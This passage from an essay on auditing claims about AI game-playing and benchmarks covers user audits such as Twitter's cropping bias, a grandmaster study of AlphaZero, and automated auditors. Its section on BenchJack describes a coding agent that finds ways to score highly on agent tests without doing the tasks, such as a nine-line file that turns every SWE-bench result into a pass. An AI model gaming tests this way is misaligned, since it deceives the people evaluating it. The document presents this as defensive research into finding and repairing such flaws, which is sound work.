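For example, an entry on AlphaZero's first match might have recorded the complaint that Stockfish had too little memory. It would have described a test of two copies of Stockfish that differed only in memory, in which the copy with more memory led by 7 Elo, with a range of −5 to +23. It would have listed the effect of memory as probably small and the effect of the clock as still untested.

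Someone has to write these entries. Shen and colleagues found that users who investigated faulty software together had no good way to track each other's findings. They suggest having some participants summarise what the others have tried, and letting users vote for the most serious reports. Votes can show which problems worry people, but two of Shen and colleagues' own cases illustrate that they are a poor guide to which objections are true.

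In the first case, small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to advertise. The accusation got wide publicity and led to lawsuits, but the businesses never proved it and lost. (The authors write that there were almost 700 lawsuits, but the title of an article they cite refers to nearly 700 complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission.) In the second, users of Booking.com gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category and found that its overall score was still 2.5 out of 10. The test, which anyone could repeat, attracted little attention, but Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1.

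The log should be on a site that the laboratory can't edit by itself. Shen and colleagues point out that a company might suppress discussion of its faults on its own platform. Even an honest company may delete an embarrassing post, as Weil did, and leave later readers unsure what it had claimed.

### What earlier exercises were designed to do

Companies and researchers have involved experts and users in many ways, only some of them meant to find faults. Contests such as the NetHack Challenge and StarSkirmish rank programs, whereas OpenAI set up the Arena partly to learn how people could exploit its Dota 2 bots.

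Four chess grandmasters took part in a study that was mainly about teaching. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They called these patterns concepts. They kept a concept only if it helped them to train a weaker version of AlphaZero, a test that eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that human games could explain as well as AlphaZero's games did. They then chose chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts and used them as puzzles:

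1. Each grandmaster solved 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept.
2. The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in the same puzzles.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. These percentages are based on few puzzles. Together, the grandmasters solved 13 out of 52 at first and 24 out of 52 at the end, and the fourth improved by a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's lines, so the scores may have risen because the later puzzles were easier. The researchers acknowledged that the difficulty varied.

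An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster who found a better move would have lost a mark, so the scores couldn't be used to find AlphaZero's mistakes. A laboratory could turn the exercise into an audit by adding positions where an independent engine rejects the agent's move, without telling the grandmasters which ones. The laboratory could then see whether they had learned to recognise good ideas or only to imitate the agent.

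The grandmasters' written comments were closer to an audit. They called some of the ideas new, and one grandmaster described a plan as "not natural". But an auditor would still need to search a database of games to check whether anyone had played these ideas before.

Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models have played chess and other games since August 2025, has used well-known players mainly as commentators. Hikaru Nakamura and Magnus Carlsen, among others, discussed games from the first chess tournament for online viewers. Good commentary shows an audience how a model blunders, which the score alone can't do. But the broadcasts were closer to publicity than to an audit, because a commentator has to explain the move on the screen and keep people watching, which leaves little time to inspect the harness or compare hundreds of games.

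Twitter's 2021 bias bounty, which was designed to find faults, grew out of an unplanned audit by users. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague. The site's automatic cropping kept only him, even after he swapped their positions and reposted it. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the crop always showed McConnell. When somebody suggested that the tie colors might explain this, a user swapped McConnell's red tie with Obama's blue one and got the same result. Twitter had tested the program for bias before using it. After the users' tests, it promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

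The following year, the company released the cropping code and offered prizes for evidence of harm. Bogdan Kulynych won by altering computer-generated faces and showing that the program favoured younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned ones. Shen and colleagues note that such bounties depend on entrants with technical skills. They suggest first asking a wide range of ordinary users what they suspect, then having specialists test those suspicions systematically. Twitter's bounty roughly followed this order, because the entrants could build on what users had noticed in 2020.

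Shen and colleagues call this kind of investigation by users "everyday algorithm auditing". They collected 15 cases and studied four in depth. Typically, somebody noticed a fault during normal use and told others, who tested possible explanations. Sometimes the company then changed its software. The researchers started with prominent cases they already knew and searched the news for more, so the collection can't show how often users are right.

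A crowd's attention can be uneven. In 2019 a user complained that Twitter's cropping cut off the heads of two women but not those of two men in the same picture, and hardly anyone investigated. The researchers considered several reasons for the uneven attention but couldn't settle on one. A laboratory that relies on volunteers should therefore assign someone to each part of its claim, including the dull ones.

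### What an audit costs the players

Volunteers may end up doing a company's testing without pay. Bloom began his list for his own use, and AI companies later turned it into an informal benchmark. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used Gemini to go through 700 problems marked open on the site. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. It can be fair for a company to get a ready-made test in exchange for correcting some of the site's entries, but people who maintain the records for an audit should be paid like the other auditors.

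Auditors who dispute a popular result may also face abuse, especially if the company or the agent has many fans. The laboratory can let them publish under the names they use in their community, as long as the person running the audit knows who they are and has checked them for conflicts of interest. It can also name a staff member to handle complaints about the report, so that angry readers have less reason to contact the auditors.

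An auditor might leak secret test material by showing an unreleased level in a video or pasting it into a chatbot. Epoch AI expects published solutions to its 68 problems to end up in the training data of later models, so for each model it plans to leave out any problem that somebody solved before the model's training data ends. For a game, the laboratory could give the auditors half of the levels and keep the rest sealed. If it publishes a checksum of the sealed files in advance, people can later confirm that it didn't replace them.

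The hardest problem to avoid is that players' judgement becomes less useful as agents improve. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because there was no point once AI began to solve them. Terence Tao, one of the site's most active users, has stepped back from it to concentrate on his own work. Wouter van Doorn, another leading contributor, who works in customer support, says that current AI systems are clearly better at mathematics than he is. But he enjoys mathematics as much as ever and still finds simpler and more general versions of the AI systems' proofs.

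In chess, four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of their puzzles before they saw its lines. The researchers had picked positions that were hard even for AlphaZero, but the result still suggests that a grandmaster's disagreement is weak evidence of a mistake by a much stronger program. Players remain good judges of whether the clock was fair, whether the opponent was the right one and whether the recording is complete, because they don't need to play better than the agent to judge these things.

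### What automated auditors can take over

Programs can now do much of the routine searching for faults. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to look for ways of scoring highly on a test without doing the task. It works in three stages:

1. It maps how the test runs, where the score comes from and which files the tested agent can change.
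2. It searches for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers that the agent can read or a scorer that trusts files the agent has written.
3. It writes an exploit and runs it through the official test, using only information and actions that a tested agent would have.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular tests of AI agents and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faulty software, it needed only a nine-line file. The testing software loads this file automatically, and the file changes every result to a pass. Some of the flaws are less serious, and some can't be exploited on their own.

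The researchers also had another coding agent repair the tests. The original exploit then almost always failed, but BenchJack often found a new one. The repairs cut the share of tasks it could cheat on by more than half in only four tests. After up to three rounds of repairs, that share was below 10 per cent in all four and zero in two. Several of the other tests had a basic design weakness, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same place, and needed rebuilding. A laboratory should therefore run a tool of this kind before it invites players, while it can still change the design.

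Automated testers can also play. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) describe a system they built at the game company Riot Games. They gave language models tools for walking, talking, trading and fighting in a role-playing game. The game was unpublished, so the models couldn't have read a walkthrough. For the main test, they prepared 48 quests in two versions, one with a planted fault and one without. The agents couldn't see the source code or the list of faults.

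| Model | Planted faults found | Reports | Share of reports confirmed | Other faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 48 | 67 | 98.5% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 of 48 | 56 | 89.3% | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 of 48 | 74 | 95.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 of 48 | 36 | 91.7% | 3 |

The best models found 64.6 per cent of the planted faults, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 50 to 77 per cent. None of Astra's reports was false, although one was inconclusive. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model that could read the source code and the list of planted faults. It came from the same company as three of the four models it judged, so a person should check a sample of its decisions before anyone relies on the small differences in accuracy.

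Planted faults can also help to estimate how many accidental ones an audit missed. Astra found 11 accidental faults. If it found the same share of these as of the planted ones (64.6%), there were about 11/0.646 = 17, and it missed six. Accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones, in which case it missed more than six. A laboratory could use the same method with human auditors, provided it tells them that some of the faults are deliberate.

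The running costs are low. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Luna finished the game's main story for a median of $0.69, although its character couldn't die and won every fight instantly. The researchers also had a model turn a successful run into a fixed script, which completed the game in 7.6 minutes without using a language model. A studio can run such a script after every change to check whether the quests still work.

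These agents mostly read the game's internal data and gave commands such as "talk to this character". They could therefore miss faults that a human player would encounter in the buttons, the camera or the timing of a fight. The researchers could make the agents play aggressively or peacefully by changing the instructions, but they don't claim that this reproduces how people behave. They hope that automated testing will leave human testers more time to judge whether the game is good.

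An audit of an AI agent could divide the work in a similar way. Programs can search the scoring code for loopholes, replay thousands of games and flag the unusual ones. People still have to decide whether a trick breaks the spirit of the game, which rival makes a fair baseline and whether the announcement describes the result correctly. GPT-5 found papers that Bloom had missed, and a language model could similarly search players' forums and old records for earlier uses of a strategy claimed to be new. A player who knows the game would then check whether the old and new strategies are the same.
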